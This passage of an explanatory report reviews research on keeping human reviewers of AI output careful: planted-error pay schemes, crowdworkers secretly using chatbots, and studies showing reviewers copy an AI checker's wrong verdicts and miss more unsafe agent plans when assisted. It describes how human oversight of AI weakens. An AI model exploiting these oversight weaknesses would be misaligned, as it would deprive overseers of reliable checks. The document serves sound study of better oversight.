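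In the simplest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so the reviewer's best choice of effort is e = R × p. With pay of R = $5 per correct answer and an AI error rate of p = 10%, effort is 0.5 and the reviewer catches half of the wrong suggestions. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, effort falls to 0.05. To bring effort back to 0.5, the developer would have to pay $50 per correct answer, and nearly all of that money would go to answers the AI had already got right. Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse and credit Bastani and Cachon (2025) with an earlier version of the result.

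Random spot checks don't solve the problem of keeping reviewers careful when the AI is rarely wrong. Neither does paying reviewers for agreeing with each other, because these payments still depend on how often the AI is wrong. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that pays for accuracy alone, the cost of maintaining effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches 0. If reviewers are indifferent to risk, the cost grows at least in proportion to log(1/p).

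This general result covers only payment rules that must work at every error rate. A developer who knows the error rate could pay only for perfect batches. In the same model, with p at 1%, a bonus of about $82 for getting all 100 emails in a batch right also makes 0.5 the best level of effort, at an average cost of about $0.50 per email. The scheme isn't very practical, because the developer would need to know the right answer for all 100 emails and reviewers would lose the whole bonus on 39% of batches.

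Yin and colleagues' own solution is to make a share ρ of the suggestions deliberately wrong and pay a bonus, b, for each one that the reviewer corrects. The best choice of effort is then e = ρ × b, which doesn't depend on p. With 5% of suggestions planted and a $10 bonus, effort is 0.5 however good the AI becomes:

| AI error rate | Payment per correct answer needed for an effort of 0.5 | Average cost per email | Average cost per email of the planted-error bonus |
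|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $0.25 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $0.25 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $0.25 |

The dollar amounts depend on the assumption that an effort of 0.5 costs the reviewer 12.5 cents per email, and the bonus comes on top of a basic fee. Planting more errors makes reviewers work harder but leaves fewer reviews that the developer can use. If the basic fee is w and planted errors cost nothing to make, the best share to plant is:

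ρ = (√(w × (w + b²)) − w) / b²

With a fee of $1 and a bonus of $10, this is 9%, far more than the 2% in the measurement example.

The scheme depends on how likely reviewers think it is that the email they are checking is planted. If 5% of emails are planted but reviewers think an ordinary email has only a 4% chance of being one of them, their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can recognise every planted error before they start checking, their effort on ordinary emails falls to zero.

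Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated workers who follow these formulas. On a survey of political opinions, it cost about 80% less than the comparison methods for equally precise estimates. It still did better when the workers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly to the bonus as planned. Real reviewers may care about their work, misjudge the odds or resent being tested, so how much the scheme would save with them is unknown.

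### Paying people for their preferences

Many preference judgements have no right answer, so a developer can't easily plant a wrong one. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues study how to monitor and pay reviewers in this case. Their model treats careless judgements as coin flips and assumes that the share of careful judgements is the same for every kind of item.

Checking against an expert works poorly here because two careful people often disagree. In a best-case calculation for three of four public datasets, an expert had to check 100 to 500 of a reviewer's judgements to tell fairly reliably whether the reviewer had guessed on some items. If a reviewer makes 1,000 judgements a week, the developer might as well hire the expert to make them. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer repeat-item checks, which don't require the reviewer and the expert to share tastes.

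This recommendation depends heavily on the coin-flip assumption. A reviewer who always picks the longer answer, or pastes both answers into a chatbot, takes little care but would easily pass a repeat-item check. If pay depends on that check, these shortcuts are the easiest way to earn the full amount.

Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of paying reviewers. A bonus scheme pays a fixed extra amount to reviewers who pass a threshold, while a linear scheme pays a little more for every check passed. Neither works as well for the developer as seeing directly how careful each reviewer is. With n checked items, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus scheme and 1/n under the linear one. Going from 100 to 400 checked items cuts the shortfall by about 56% with a bonus and 75% with linear pay. The bonus does worse because it mainly motivates reviewers near the threshold,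 and someone well above it gains little from extra care. These formulas apply when n is large, so they don't show which scheme is cheaper for a small project. Liu and colleagues didn't try either scheme on real reviewers.

### Reviewers who pass the task to an AI

The best recent measurement of how often paid online workers use AI assistance comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants, to records of the workers' 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise detectably over more than three years. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

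Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the others, including all 60 in which the study's instructions visibly prohibited AI. Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't check choices, ratings or other short answers, which make up most preference data. Just over half of the assisted submissions included such answers.

The 1% figure may not apply to people who review AI output for a living. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the estimate, but most also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see, which lowers it. AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and reviewing AI output can be long and well-paid work.

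Other estimates are much higher. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used AI to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used it on open-ended questions. These figures mostly count people or come from writing tasks, so the rate across all submissions could still be low.

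Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed researchers who collect written answers online. Of 100 with relevant experience, 44 had noticed AI-written answers in their data. Their most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44, and only 5 had used automated detectors. Reviewers who only choose between two answers leave no writing style to check, so developers have to rely on speed and other patterns across many judgements. Because a few workers account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker across studies instead of testing each answer separately. Removing the 5% of workers who used AI most would have cut the rate of AI use in their data from 1% to 0.4%.

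Platforms have had more success at keeping out AI agents that complete whole studies without a person. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. A person can still pass the check and then ask a chatbot for the answers, and newer agents may pass more often.

### AI help that developers provide

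Developers can also give reviewers an AI assistant on purpose. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in AI-written code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The paper also mentions a trade-off in the OpenAI study between finding more problems and avoiding made-up ones.

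Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested which kinds of AI assistance help reviewers. Reviewers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual reviewers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of reviewers was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers then gave separate groups of reviewers different parts of the checker's output for these sentences.

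The only version that improved accuracy overall showed search results and quotations from web pages, without the checker's reasoning or verdict. When the checker was right, reviewers with this help were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% without help. When the checker was wrong, they did about as well as reviewers without help. Reviewers who saw the verdict along with the reasoning did better still when the checker was right (84% to 86%), but significantly worse than unaided reviewers when it was wrong.

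With practice, reviewers stopped benefiting from the quotations. In a later round, reviewers from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set without help, and seeing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate on the difficult sentences.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items and took the most common answer of three people for each item. One form of help listed up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Another split the task into smaller questions, most of which the AI had already answered.

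| Type of help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on items that the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36–37% |
| List of possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but reviewers with the list corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. The AI used for the list was wrong on about 1,370 items when it answered alone. Unaided reviewers got about 500 of those right, and reviewers with the list got about 280 right. A developer collecting corrections as training data would therefore get over 40% fewer from reviewers with the list.

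Reviewers who had help also raised fewer false alarms but missed more real problems. Without help, reviewers recognised 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, compared with 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so the groups may have differed for reasons other than the help. Jain and colleagues compared groups that worked at the same time on the same sentences, and their results make it more likely that people do repeat an assistant's mistakes.

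*EduPanel* looks more favourable to AI assistance, since the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. But the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, which may have moved those scores closer to the AI's.

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which similar steps reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Shi and colleagues suggest testing the remedy on safety tasks, especially on answers where the AI is confident but wrong. Recording a judgement first takes more time, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

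### Breaks, rotation and practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend several changes to working conditions. They draw on research into automation and attention, but their paper argues for these changes without testing them. The costs below are estimates for the five email reviewers, who can check 3,000 emails a week:

| Recommendation | Intended benefit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Less fatigue | 500 reviews a week for a ten-minute break every hour |
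| Rotation between tasks, or between work with and without AI | Less fatigue and less dependence on the AI | Training in several tasks, and slower work after each switch |
| Reviewing related actions together | Fewer interruptions, and a clearer view of how the actions fit together | Longer reviews, in which a single error may be easier to miss |
| Regular practice without AI | Reviewers keep the skill to recognise bad work | 100 reviews a week for one hour per reviewer |

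They also suggest using missed planted errors to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or more training. Three consecutive misses would be a more sensible trigger than a single miss, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will miss three in a row 6% of the time, while one who catches 20% will do so 51% of the time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the results to judge performance.

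With a ten-minute break every hour, the team checks 2,500 emails a week instead of 3,000. To find the same number of flaws, it has to raise its detection rate by a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%. A smaller rise might still be worthwhile, because a smaller share of the approved emails would contain a flaw.

Planted errors can also be used to test whether breaks have this effect. The developer could choose at random which days include breaks, then compare detection rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, the developer would need about 385 planted errors on days with breaks and another 385 on days without. At 60 a week, that would take about 13 weeks, or longer if reviewers tend to catch and miss the same errors.
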